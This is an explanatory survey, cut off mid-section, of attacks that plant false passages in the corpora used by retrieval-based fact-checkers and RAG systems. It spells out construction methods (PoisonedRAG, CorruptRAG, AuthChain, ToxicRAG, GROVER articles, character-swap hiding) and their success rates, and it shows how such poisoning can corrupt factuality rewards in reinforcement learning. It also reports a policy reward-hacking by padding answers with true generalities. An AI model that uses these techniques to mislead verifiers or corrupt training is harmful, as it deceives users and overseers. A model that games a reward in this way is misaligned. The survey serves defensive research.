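# Deliberate poisoning of the web pages and document collections that fact-checking verifiers rely on

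## How does a fact-checker that reads retrieved pages become a reward?

An automatic fact-checker, or *verifier*, takes a statement, searches for relevant documents, and asks a language model whether those documents support it. The documents it can draw on form its *evidence corpus*, which may be an encyclopedia, a folder of saved pages or the whole web. *Evidence poisoning* means deliberately placing false documents in that corpus so that the verifier retrieves them and returns the wrong verdict. This may be *false support*, where the verifier marks a false claim as "supported", or *false refutation*, where it marks a true claim as "refuted".

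Language models often state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. Researchers first used these verifiers to count such errors in finished models. By 2023 they were also using them in training, at first to pick the more accurate of two answers as the one a model should learn to prefer, and more recently to score a model's answers while the training runs. In reinforcement learning, a model (the *policy*) writes answers, a scoring program gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A number based on a verifier's verdicts is called a *factuality reward*. When training uses this reward, a planted page that spoils a verdict can also affect how the policy is adjusted.

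*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses an example claim that is easy to trace from fact-check to reward: "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." Suppose someone asks the policy for a short history of Nvidia, the American chip company, and the founding is one of ten claims in the reply. One version of the reply correctly gives the year as 1993, while another wrongly gives it as 1995.

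### Turning an answer into verdicts

The fact-checker first splits the answer into pieces small enough to check. According to *SAGE* (2025), a later paper on search-based grading, FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into "atomic" facts and compares each with Wikipedia pages. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) keeps FActScore's splitting prompt nearly unchanged. A language model then replaces vague references with names, drops claims not worth checking, and queries Google about each remaining one.

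Song and colleagues built VeriScore because, they argue, both earlier methods extract everything. Their samples from SAFE include claims like "3.2 is a number". VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state. The extracting model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace the pronouns in "he founded it in 1993" with names. Three annotators compared the claims extracted by SAFE and VeriScore, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. To save time and money, the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check, which is meant to discard trivia, so the result probably overstates VeriScore's advantage somewhat.

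VeriScore then sends each claim, word for word, to Google through a commercial service named Serper. Anyone who can guess what the policy will assert about Nvidia's founding can therefore guess the query. Google acts as the *retriever*, the component that ranks documents by relevance and passes on the best few, called the *top-k*, with k at most ten here. The verifier's language model reads only the title, link and snippet of each result and never opens the page. Human annotators working through the same kind of list found the first result informative, for or against the claim, in 35.6% of cases and the last in 13.3%.

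The verifier then judges the claim against the search results. Under VeriScore's definition, a claim is supported only if the results support every part of it (Huang as founder, the year, the place) and no result contradicts any part. It is contradicted if some result contradicts at least one part. It is inconclusive if the results neither support nor contradict some part, or if they conflict with one another. Applied strictly, this rule makes it easier to stop a true claim from being rated "supported" than to get a false one rated that way. One planted result that gives 1995 is enough to stop the true claim, even beside nine genuine results that give 1993, whereas the false claim is rated "supported" only if no result in the top-k contradicts it. Only experiments can show whether a language model applies the rule this strictly.

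Song and colleagues also had annotators label 320 claims taken from model answers. They marked 55% as supported, 40% as inconclusive for want of evidence, and just 2.8% as contradicted. Since contradictions were so rare, the team merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" label, so a claim that lacks evidence is treated the same as one that has been refuted. The low contradiction rate suggests that when a model makes something up, search results far more often lack evidence about it than contradict it. An attacker could therefore plant a page supporting an obscure falsehood, and the verifier might find no pages that contradict it. Nvidia's founding year is a harder target, because many pages give it.

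The judging model also makes mistakes when no one is attacking it. The best open model that Song and colleagues fine-tuned for the task reached an F1 score of 0.841 against the human labels, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

*EAVer* (2026) combines these stages by training a single model to group claims, search adaptively, reuse evidence it has already found and give the verdicts. Its queries are presumably harder for an outsider to predict than VeriScore's, but it still depends on what the search returns.

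### Two formulas

A list of verdicts must be combined into one number before it can be used to train a model. VeriScore does this to evaluate finished models, using precision and recall. If $S$ of the $|C|$ extracted claims are supported, precision is $P = S/|C|$ and recall is $R = \min(S/K, 1)$, where $K$ is the median number of claims in answers of that kind. The score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$.

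Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, keep VeriScore's verdicts and drop its recall, since they regard $K$ as a "semi-arbitrary constant". Their reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(y \mid x) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}(y_{ans} \succ y_{ref}),$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims. The first term is precision, with 1 added below the line so that an answer without claims does not cause a division by zero. The second pays for detail, with diminishing returns. The third pays $\mu$ if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the model as it stood before training, and nothing otherwise. A reply in the wrong format gets −1 outright.

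The reward needs the second and third terms because a model can get perfect precision by stating one safe fact instead of fifty, or by stating correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, the Meta team asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney, then filled the rest of the answer with correct facts about immigration law. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its score without improving what the score should measure. Unlike in poisoning, the fact-checker's verdicts in the Wildes case were right.

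A second group, whose lead author is a different Chen, went for something blunter. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, define

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction between } (x,y) \text{ and } C(x,y), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $C(x,y)$ is the set of top-k passages retrieved for that prompt and answer. There is no claim extraction here. The verifier reads the whole answer against the passages in a single pass, and one contradiction anywhere costs the answer everything.

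In the Nvidia reply, nine claims are correct and the tenth gives the year as 1995 instead of 1993. Without its other two terms, the first formula scores this reply 9/11, about 0.82. The binary formula scores it 0, provided that some retrieved passage gives 1993 and the verifier detects the contradiction. Correcting the year raises the first score to 10/11, about 0.91, and the binary score to 1.

The formulas also treat missing evidence differently. If no retrieved passage mentions the founding year, VeriScore counts the claim as unsupported and the reward drops, whereas the binary reward doesn't penalize the claim. To get "1995" rewarded, an attacker would therefore have to supply a page that supports it under VeriScore, but would only need to keep the contradicting pages out of the top-k under the binary reward.

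### The update, and what training achieved

Both teams use the number to update the policy with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and answer $i$ receives the reward $r_i$. Its *advantage*, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$, is how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. GRPO makes every token (word or piece of a word) of an above-average answer more probable, and every token of a below-average answer less probable, in proportion to the advantage. If four replies to the Nvidia prompt earn binary rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the good reply has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain by shifting a token's probability,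 and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of itself. PPO, an older method, uses a separate value network that is typically about as large as the policy, which GRPO replaces with the group average.

The policy therefore learns only from differences in score within the group. When all the replies score the same, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly set the advantage to zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly every answer scores alike, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, without the division. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues follow that variant and subtract only the mean, while Chen, Asai and colleagues keep the division. The choice affects how much one wrong verdict can change the policy.

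As for results, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on about 4,000 synthetic questions with four answers per prompt, after a preparatory round of ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Averaged over six benchmarks, precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1% and the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 29.0. A GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 54.4% of the time. The preparatory round alone had brought precision to 55.9%, so roughly half of the gain came before the reinforcement learning began. And the headline run set $\lambda$ to zero, which means that the detail term in the published formula played no part in the published result. Their trials with other weights are worth setting out:

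| Detail weight λ | Relevance weight μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The run with the highest precision (74.5%) produced the answers that the judge rated lowest, because the policy had padded them with true generalities. A policy trained this way drifts towards whatever the verifier rewards.

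The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow to be a practical reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, with 32 high-end graphics processors reserved for claim extraction and verification. For the final evaluation they returned to the original VeriScore, which uses different language models, partly to show that the policy had not merely learned the quirks of one judge. This was a sensible precaution, but both versions search Google, so a false page that led the reward system to accept a false claim could do the same in the evaluation. No human checked the answers; the researchers cite an estimate that this would cost $4 per answer.

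Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and measured its hallucination rate, the share of claims or answers that are wrong. The rate fell from 61.9% to 37.5% in long answers and from 60.6% to 27.6% in short question answering. The "44.4%" reduction in wrong answers that the abstract reports for PopQA, a set of factual questions, is in percentage points, from 71.2% to 26.8%. The short-answer results deserve more trust than most numbers in this field because they are graded against answer keys instead of retrieved pages. Much of the short-answer improvement comes from the model declining to answer, which it did on 55.2% of the PopQA questions after training. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

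For comparison, the same team trained Qwen3-8B on a VeriScore reward and got 40.6% on long answers and 42.3% on short ones. That model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2, while the model trained on the binary reward scored 53.9. But the team's description of the VeriScore baseline mentions no relevance term, so the comparison appears to test only half of the rival method. The table above shows how leaving out that term affects helpfulness.

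*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) re-ran both rewards on several models and found that the gains in combined VeriScore varied by model. On Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised the score by about 6.5 points from 61.5. On Qwen3-8B, the score barely changed from its starting value of 65.6; it was 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with the binary reward. On Qwen3-4B, both rewards lowered the score slightly. Luo and colleagues were promoting their own method, and their metric counts recall, so a policy gains little on it by learning to say less. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a factuality reward, clean or corrupted, always changes a policy much.

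### Where the evidence sits

Evidence corpora come in three kinds. The first is a fixed snapshot, such as the July 2025 copy of Wikipedia that Li and colleagues used to check claims before their reinforcement learning started. The second is a set of pages saved in advance for each prompt, which Chen, Asai and colleagues gave their verifier. The third is the live web, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues searched during training.

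A developer can change which corpus the fact-checker searches. *FactAlign* (2024) describes running SAFE with a Wikipedia retriever instead of Google to save money. The counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with those from the original at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively. The tests used encyclopedic questions and neither corpus was under attack, so they show that the two are near-substitutes under those conditions. Their exposure to an attacker is very different, because an attacker can publish a web page but can't edit last year's copy of Wikipedia.

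These designs assume that the documents they use are reliable. Chen, Asai and colleagues define their datastore as consisting of "reliable documents", but these are whatever web pages Google returned, up to ten per prompt. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a paper on speeding up VeriScore, defines a verifiable claim as one that a reader could check against "reliable external sources". Both papers make reliability part of a definition, and evidence poisoning attacks that assumption.

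### Poisoning and its neighbours

Several other things can corrupt what a model reads, and they call for different remedies.

An honest error is a page that gives the wrong founding year for Nvidia because its writer misremembered it or copied it from a careless source. It looks the same to the verifier as a planted page and can do as much damage to a verdict, but nobody wrote it to match a query. Independent mistakes also tend to disagree, so one page might give 1992 and another 1994. An attacker picks one wrong year, such as 1995, repeats it on as many pages as the budget allows, and words each page to rank for the query that the verifier will send. Copied mistakes are harder to distinguish from an attack because they also agree with one another.

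*Prompt injection* also relies on a planted document, but this one contains an instruction telling the language model which verdict to return. The document need not contain any falsehoods about Nvidia. A filter that detects and strips instructions could stop this attack, but it would miss a plain sentence with the wrong year in it, which has the same form as any other evidence. A single page can carry both an instruction and a false claim.

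Poisoned training text is false writing that someone plants where developers collect data to train a model. The model learns the false claim during training, and deleting the page afterwards doesn't undo that. Poisoning the evidence for an ordinary fact-checker works only while the planted page is among the top-k retrieved results, so once the page is gone, the next verdict can be correct. A factuality reward combines the two, because it turns the fact-checker's verdicts into a score used to train another model, the policy. The policy never reads the planted page, but training on the score changes its weights, so the effect can outlast the page.

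## How does a planted passage get retrieved and believed?

Most experiments with planted passages have attacked systems that answer questions. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a retriever finds passages relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. A verifier works the same way but takes a claim and returns a verdict. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) described the attack that most later work copies or tries to beat.

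### The attacker's problem

An attacker chooses $M$ questions, $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$, and a wrong answer $R_i$ for each. If one question asks for Nvidia's founding year, the wrong answer might be 1995. The attacker can add $N$ passages per question to the corpus $\mathcal{D}$ but can't change or delete what is already there. With $\Gamma$ standing for the whole set of planted passages, the attacker's goal is

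$$\max_{\Gamma} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\, \mathcal{E}(Q_i; \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)) = R_i\big],$$

where $\mathcal{E}(Q_i; \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)$ is the set of $k$ passages that the retriever ranks highest for $Q_i$ once the planted ones are in the corpus. The indicator equals 1 when the model's answer matches $R_i$ and 0 otherwise. The average is therefore the *attack success rate*, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer.

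The attacker can't read the corpus or query the language model. In the *black-box* version, they can't query or inspect the retriever either. In the *white-box* version, they have the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a developer uses a public retriever, as Nvidia does by default in ChatRTX. Both versions assume that the attacker knows the question. To attack VeriScore, they would have to guess how the policy will phrase the claim.

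To solve the problem directly, an attacker would have to trace how each word of a planted passage affects the answer of a language model they can't inspect. Zou and colleagues instead set two conditions that each planted passage should meet on its own.

A planted passage meets the *retrieval condition* if it is among the k passages the retriever scores highest (the top-k). The retrievers in these experiments use an encoder for questions, $f_Q$, and an encoder for passages, $f_T$, to turn text into lists of numbers called embeddings. A passage $T$ is scored by how similar its embedding is to that of the question $Q$, $\mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))$, usually measured by their dot product. Text that resembles the question in wording and subject tends to score high, whether or not it is true.

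The *generation condition* is that the model answers $R$ when the planted passage is the only one it reads. Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary, but this one is closer to a rule of thumb, because a passage that meets it can still fail when the model also reads a true passage. In one of their failed attacks, GPT-4 read a planted passage that credited the carol "What Child Is This?" to John Newton and a genuine one that credited William Chatterton Dix, and it answered Dix.

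### Splitting the passage in two

A passage that meets one of the two conditions well can fail the other. One that only repeats the question ranks very high but contains no answer. When the team planted such passages for Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the retriever returned all of them, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. Passages containing only the false statement succeeded on 69% of the questions, even though the retriever missed about half of these passages.

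An attacker can build each passage by joining two pieces of text end to end, written $P = S \oplus I$. $S$ gets the passage retrieved, and $I$ contains the falsehood.

The attacker first has a language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) draft $I$, about 30 words that would lead a reader to the wrong answer, $R$. The attacker then gives a model this draft as its only source and asks it the question. If the model doesn't answer $R$, the attacker requests a new draft, up to 50 times. This limit hardly mattered in practice, since the averages for the three question sets ranged from 1.2 to 2.7 queries per passage.

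In the black-box version, $S$ is the question itself. No text is more similar to the question, and putting it in front of $I$ doesn't weaken the false statement. A passage targeting the Nvidia claim would open with the claim, worded as the verifier is likely to send it, and then say that Nvidia was founded in 1995.

In the white-box version, the attacker searches for a better opening:

$$S = \arg\max_{S'} \; \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(S' \oplus I)\big).$$

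HotFlip, an older method for fooling text classifiers, starts from the question and swaps words wherever the retriever's gradients predict a higher score. This takes about 26 seconds per passage and leaves a string of half-random words in front of the false statement. A method that only swaps in synonyms produces more natural text but takes two to three times as long.

### What the attack achieved

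The team tested the attack on three question sets, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions and HotpotQA use Wikipedia, and HotpotQA's questions need facts from more than one passage. MS-MARCO uses web documents found by Microsoft's Bing search engine. The researchers drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each set, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five passages per question. The retriever passed five passages to the language model for each question. The team tested eight models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna. Before the attack, PaLM 2 answered between 70% and 83% of the questions correctly, depending on the set.

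| Question set | Genuine passages | Black-box success, eight models (%) | White-box success, eight models (%) | Planted share of the top 5, black-box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 88–97 | 94–99 | 96 |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 93–99 | 91–99 | 100 |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89–96 | 74–93 | 89 |

In the black-box attack on Natural Questions, PaLM 2 and GPT-4 gave the wrong answer most often, at 97%. Access to the retriever helped the attacker little, since copying the question into the passage already put most planted passages in the top five. On HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, PaLM 2 gave the wrong answer slightly less often in the white-box version. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip's word swaps garble the passage and that a readable question at the top helps steer the model.

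The scoring slightly overstates the attack's success because it counts any reply that contains the wrong answer. Some planted passages say the wrong answer is true in an alternate universe, and GPT-4 sometimes repeated this before giving the real answer. When the researchers read the replies, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

They also attacked a simple fact-checker. For each of 100 claims from FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, they chose a wrong verdict and planted five passages supporting it. The black-box attack produced the chosen verdict for 97% of the claims and the white-box attack for 88%. The retriever returned nearly all the planted passages, so the model judged most claims without any genuine evidence. The team didn't report separate results for false support and false refutation.

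The attack also rarely affects questions it doesn't target. In the black-box version, the system retrieved a planted passage for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the team had not targeted, and none of its answers changed as a result. An attacker must therefore prepare passages for every claim they want to target, but a developer who measures the system's general accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

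All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and several newer generations have followed, so these success rates are better evidence of how the attack works than of how often it would work on a verifier built in 2026.

### Why the size of the corpus hardly matters

Five planted passages in a corpus of 2,681,468 make up about two in every million. But the language model is given only five passages from the corpus, and on Natural Questions an average of 4.8 of those were planted.

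A planted passage competes only with the genuine passages closest to the question. Let $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots$ be the scores of the genuine passages. A single planted passage enters the top-k if it scores above $s_k$. If $k$ planted passages all score above $s_1$, they push every genuine passage out of the top-k, no matter how many there are. Adding a million passages about tennis or geology barely changes $s_1$ and $s_k$ for a question about Nvidia. Zou and colleagues tested this on 21,015,324 passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, a corpus nearly eight times as large as the first. The attack succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets, compared with 97% on the first corpus.

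The 97% figure is therefore a more modest finding than it sounds, because it measures how often a language model repeats an answer that nearly all its evidence supports, and a fact-checker is supposed to follow its evidence.

The researchers also fixed the mix directly, so that between one and five of the five passages were planted. Black-box success (in %) rose as follows:

| Planted passages among the five read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
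|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48 | 76 | 84 | 90 | 100 |
| HotpotQA | 54 | 64 | 78 | 88 | 100 |
| MS-MARCO | 44 | 65 | 84 | 93 | 99 |

A single planted passage retrieved with four genuine ones succeeded about half the time, perhaps because genuine passages often don't support the correct answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini judge the top five passages for 50 Natural Questions queries, without any planted passages. For most queries, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. The rest were retrieved because they resembled the query. A planted passage may therefore appear alongside only one or two that support the correct answer.

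The attacker doesn't have to guess the query exactly. Rewording the questions lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Attacks succeeded less often against an agent that chose its own search queries over several steps, with rates of 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. A verifier that searches adaptively, like EAVer, might gain some of the same protection.

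### One passage instead of five

Planting five passages for every claim takes more work than planting one and is easier to notice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reran PoisonedRAG with a single passage per question, and on Natural Questions its black-box version succeeded between 52% and 69% of the time across four GPT models. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, also puts the question at the front of the passage, but the rest of the passage names the correct answer, describes the sources that support it as outdated, and claims that newer data confirm the wrong answer. This gives the model a reason to discount the true passages retrieved alongside it, whereas a PoisonedRAG passage only states the falsehood. The attacker has to know the correct answer to write such a passage, which is rarely a problem with factual claims.

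CorruptRAG-AS pastes the two answers into a fixed template, and a second version, CorruptRAG-AK, has a language model rewrite the result as an ordinary-looking statement of fact. Across three question sets and four GPT models, the template succeeded between 84% and 98% of the time and the rewritten version between 85% and 97%. Success stayed about the same when the system read 30 passages instead of five. PoisonedRAG, by contrast, becomes less effective once the system reads more passages than the attacker planted. Even with five planted passages per question, its success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41% when the model read 50 passages.

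The template is close to prompt injection, since it comments on other documents instead of only describing the world. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that it is different, partly because a detector that caught 95% of prompt injections caught only 10% of their passages. That result doesn't quite settle the question, because the passages could be prompt injections that the detector missed.

According to Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, a lone planted passage is at a disadvantage because models favour answers that several passages repeat and answers that agree with what they learned in training. The team's attack, AuthChain, uses a language model to write the passage instead of copying the question into it. The model lists the people, places and relations in the question, then writes and revises a passage until it covers all of them. A second part of the passage attributes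 the false answer to a suitable institution and gives a recent date.

With one planted passage per question, AuthChain succeeded on average across six models 87.0% of the time on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG, also with one passage, averaged 59.5%, 44.8% and 56.2% on the same datasets. Newer models weren't clearly harder to fool. DeepSeek-V3-0324, the newest of the six, gave AuthChain's planted answer more often than GPT-3.5 did on two of the three datasets.

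Tests of AuthChain's separate parts show that its claims of authority are less effective at getting a passage retrieved than the part that covers the question, but more effective at getting it believed. On Natural Questions, the part that covers the question reached the top five for 93% of questions and succeeded on 62%. The authority part alone reached the top five for only 65% but succeeded on 55%. If almost every success required the passage to be retrieved, the authority part succeeded about 85% of the time when it was retrieved, compared with about two-thirds for the other part.

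In another experiment that supports this conclusion, the team took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, replaced the right answer with a wrong one in genuine documents, and mixed these with unaltered documents. When three-quarters of the documents gave the correct answer, GPT-4o adopted the false one 2.5% of the time. When the team added authority statements to the altered documents, the rate rose to 46.1%.

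*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) combines the claim of outdated facts with the appeal to authority in a short story. In the story, the true answer used to be accepted, invented events overturned it, and a list of institutions (up to 15 by default) now agrees on the false answer. A language model then answers the question from this passage alone and, if it doesn't give the false answer, revises the passage up to twice.

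Lu and colleagues compared the attacks on four small open models, with one planted passage per question for each attack. The ranges below are success rates in % across the four models:

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46 | 22–46 | 34–43 |
| CorruptRAG-AS (template) | 47–58 | 39–49 | 28–45 |
| CorruptRAG-AK (rewritten) | 73–77 | 55–63 | 58–62 |
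| AuthChain | 80–83 | 67–70 | 53–61 |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91 | 74–80 | 61–63 |

The gap between PoisonedRAG and the three strongest attacks is large enough to take seriously, but ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain is not. Each figure comes from a single run, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that different attacks may have faced different questions. They also report two success rates for ToxicRAG on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, 88% and 71%, under what appear to be the same settings. This 17-point difference is larger than any lead over the next-best attack in the table.

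The corpora were also small. The Natural Questions index held between 115 and 127 genuine passages for 100 questions, and the HotpotQA index held 200. Only MS-MARCO, with 9,139, had many genuine passages to compete with the planted ones, and there a planted passage reached the top five for 66% of the questions. ToxicRAG succeeded on 61% to 63% of those questions, so it seems to have worked almost every time the models received a planted passage.

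### The same attacks under common conditions

The CorruptRAG template succeeded at least 84% of the time in its inventors' tests. Lu and colleagues, who used different models and far smaller corpora, found that it succeeded at most 58% of the time. Success rates from separate papers are not comparable. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks, including PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG but not AuthChain, on the same five question sets and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers.

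Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions targets here, compared with 97% in the original paper. Failed retrieval can't explain the drop, because the retrieval F1 score was 0.96 in both papers. (This score combines the share of the top-k that is planted with the share of planted passages that reach the top-k.) The cause must lie in the language model, the scoring or the passages themselves. Prompt injection's success rate rose from 62% in the tests by Zou and colleagues to 94% here, reversing the ranking of the two attacks. Some attacks failed completely, including Phantom, which is meant to make a system refuse any question containing a chosen word and had a success rate of 0% on all five sets.

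The benchmark's most useful contribution is a pair of expanded versions of each question set. The team added passages that give the correct answer and closely match the question, a moderate number in one version and a large number in the other. The table gives the results for Natural Questions, with the retrieval score in brackets:

| Attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
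| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% (0.96) | 11% (0.48) | 3% (0.19) |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94% (0.91) | 16% (0.20) | 8% (0.08) |
| CorruptRAG-AS (template) | 89% (0.86) | 14% (0.07) | 0% (0.00) |
| CorruptRAG-AK (rewritten) | 88% (0.95) | 50% (0.40) | 20% (0.17) |

These figures are consistent with the test on 21 million passages. Passages about other subjects don't affect $s_k$, but true passages that closely match the question raise it, so fewer planted passages reach the top-k, and more of the other retrieved passages contradict those that do. A larger corpus therefore protects a system only if it adds true passages close to the question.

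The benchmark's introduction says the CorruptRAG template held up in the expanded sets, but the results show that the rewritten version did. Across the five question sets, the rewritten version succeeded between 47% and 66% of the time in the medium expansion and between 12% and 44% in the large one. The template never got above 18%. Zhang, Xin and colleagues evidently planted several passages per question for both versions, since a single planted passage among five retrieved would limit the retrieval score to 0.33. How one CorruptRAG passage would fare against many true ones remains open.

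Three of the 13 attacks try to make the system decline to answer specific questions, which for a verifier would mean a verdict of "not enough evidence". These attacks succeeded between 59% and 87% of the time on the original Natural Questions set, but at most 5% of the time in the medium expansion.

An attacker's choice of claim therefore matters at least as much as the wording of the passage. A claim about Nvidia's founding year resembles the expanded sets, while a claim about a small firm or a minor official is more like the original sets.

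## Can a few planted passages override true evidence?

PoisonedRAG works mainly by filling the top-k retrieved passages with planted text, so the model reads little else. A fact-checker usually still has some genuine evidence to weigh against the planted text. Two groups studied that situation in 2022, before large language models became the usual way to judge claims.

### The first attacks on fact-checkers

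Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, attacked three fact-checkers built for FEVER: KGAT, CorefBERT and MLA. Each one retrieved Wikipedia articles, picked the five sentences that best matched the claim, and passed them to a trained classifier, which returned "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The team used GROVER, a language model that writes news-style articles to fit a headline. They entered each claim as the headline and added ten of the resulting articles to the corpus. The main tests covered only claims that FEVER labels as refuted or as lacking evidence, so the attack aimed to get unfounded claims approved. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in %:

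| System | FEVER label | No attack | One of the five sentences planted | No limit on planted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT | Refuted | 72.5 | 48.6 | 42.5 |
| KGAT | Not enough information | 69.0 | 19.5 | 15.6 |
| CorefBERT | Refuted | 74.0 | 47.2 | 39.6 |
| CorefBERT | Not enough information | 72.1 | 22.4 | 17.5 |
| MLA | Refuted | 78.7 | 73.0 | 71.8 |
| MLA | Not enough information | 73.1 | 48.8 | 31.9 |

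A single planted sentence caused most of the damage, even alongside four genuine ones. Giving KGAT ten sentences instead of five barely helped, since one planted sentence still lowered its score on refuted claims by 23.7 points, compared with 23.9. When the team replaced the planted sentence with a random Wikipedia sentence, the drop shrank to under two points, so almost all the harm came from the falsehood, not from losing a true sentence.

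MLA's accuracy on refuted claims held up well under attack, mostly because of its retriever. When Du and colleagues gave MLA's classifier the sentences that KGAT's retriever had picked, this accuracy fell from 71.8% to 23.4%.

The team also replaced GROVER's articles with news stories that shared keywords with the claims, drawn from a collection of 74 million. Accuracy fell by only about three points. Ordinary pages rarely address the exact claim, while GROVER generated articles specifically for each one. In about a fifth of cases it copied the claim word for word, so the attack would probably be weaker against claims whose wording the attacker can't predict.

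Attacks on true claims failed. GROVER needed false headlines for these attacks, which Du and colleagues first generated automatically by swapping out important words. KGAT's accuracy on supported claims rose slightly, from 86.2% to 87.5%. When they wrote false headlines by hand for 100 claims, accuracy also rose, from 92% to 93%. A better text generator might have done more harm, because GROVER tended to drift back towards the truth. Given a headline calling the singer Bessie Smith a vegetarian, for example, it produced text about a choir.

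In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) distinguished planting false evidence from hiding true evidence. To hide a sentence, they replaced some of its characters with near-identical ones that a reader wouldn't notice but that garble the text for a language model. This cut the KGAT verifier's accuracy on supported claims from 89.0% to 25.9%, and about 90% of the changed verdicts became "not enough information". But the method is of little use against a page that the attacker doesn't control, because adding a disguised copy beside the original achieves nothing.

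To create passages to plant, Abdelnabi and Fritz trained a model to rewrite genuine sentences that contradicted a claim so that they agreed with it. With the original sentence still in the corpus, adding one rewritten sentence lowered KGAT's accuracy on refuted claims from 71.2% to 44%, and adding two lowered it to 38.4%. Removing the original made little further difference. Abdelnabi and Fritz had somewhat more success than Du and colleagues in getting true claims refuted, but they describe planting as hardly successful against true claims.

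KGAT and its contemporaries were small models trained on FEVER. Developers have since replaced them with general-purpose language models that can follow written instructions, so the old percentages can't be applied to a current verifier. But *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, concludes that existing systems remain vulnerable to manipulated evidence.

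### Rehearsing against a stand-in

The most detailed test of the newer kind of verifier is *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, October 2025). It assumes an attacker who can add a few passages per claim but can't query the target's retriever or language model. The passages must be readable and contain no instructions to the model.

PoisonedRAG accepts a draft if it convinces a model that reads nothing else. ADMIT sets a harder test. For a claim $C$ and the verdict $V^{\text{target}}$ that the attacker wants, it looks for a passage $p$ such that

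$$\tilde{f}(C,\; \mathcal{R} \cup \{p\}) = V^{\text{target}}.$$

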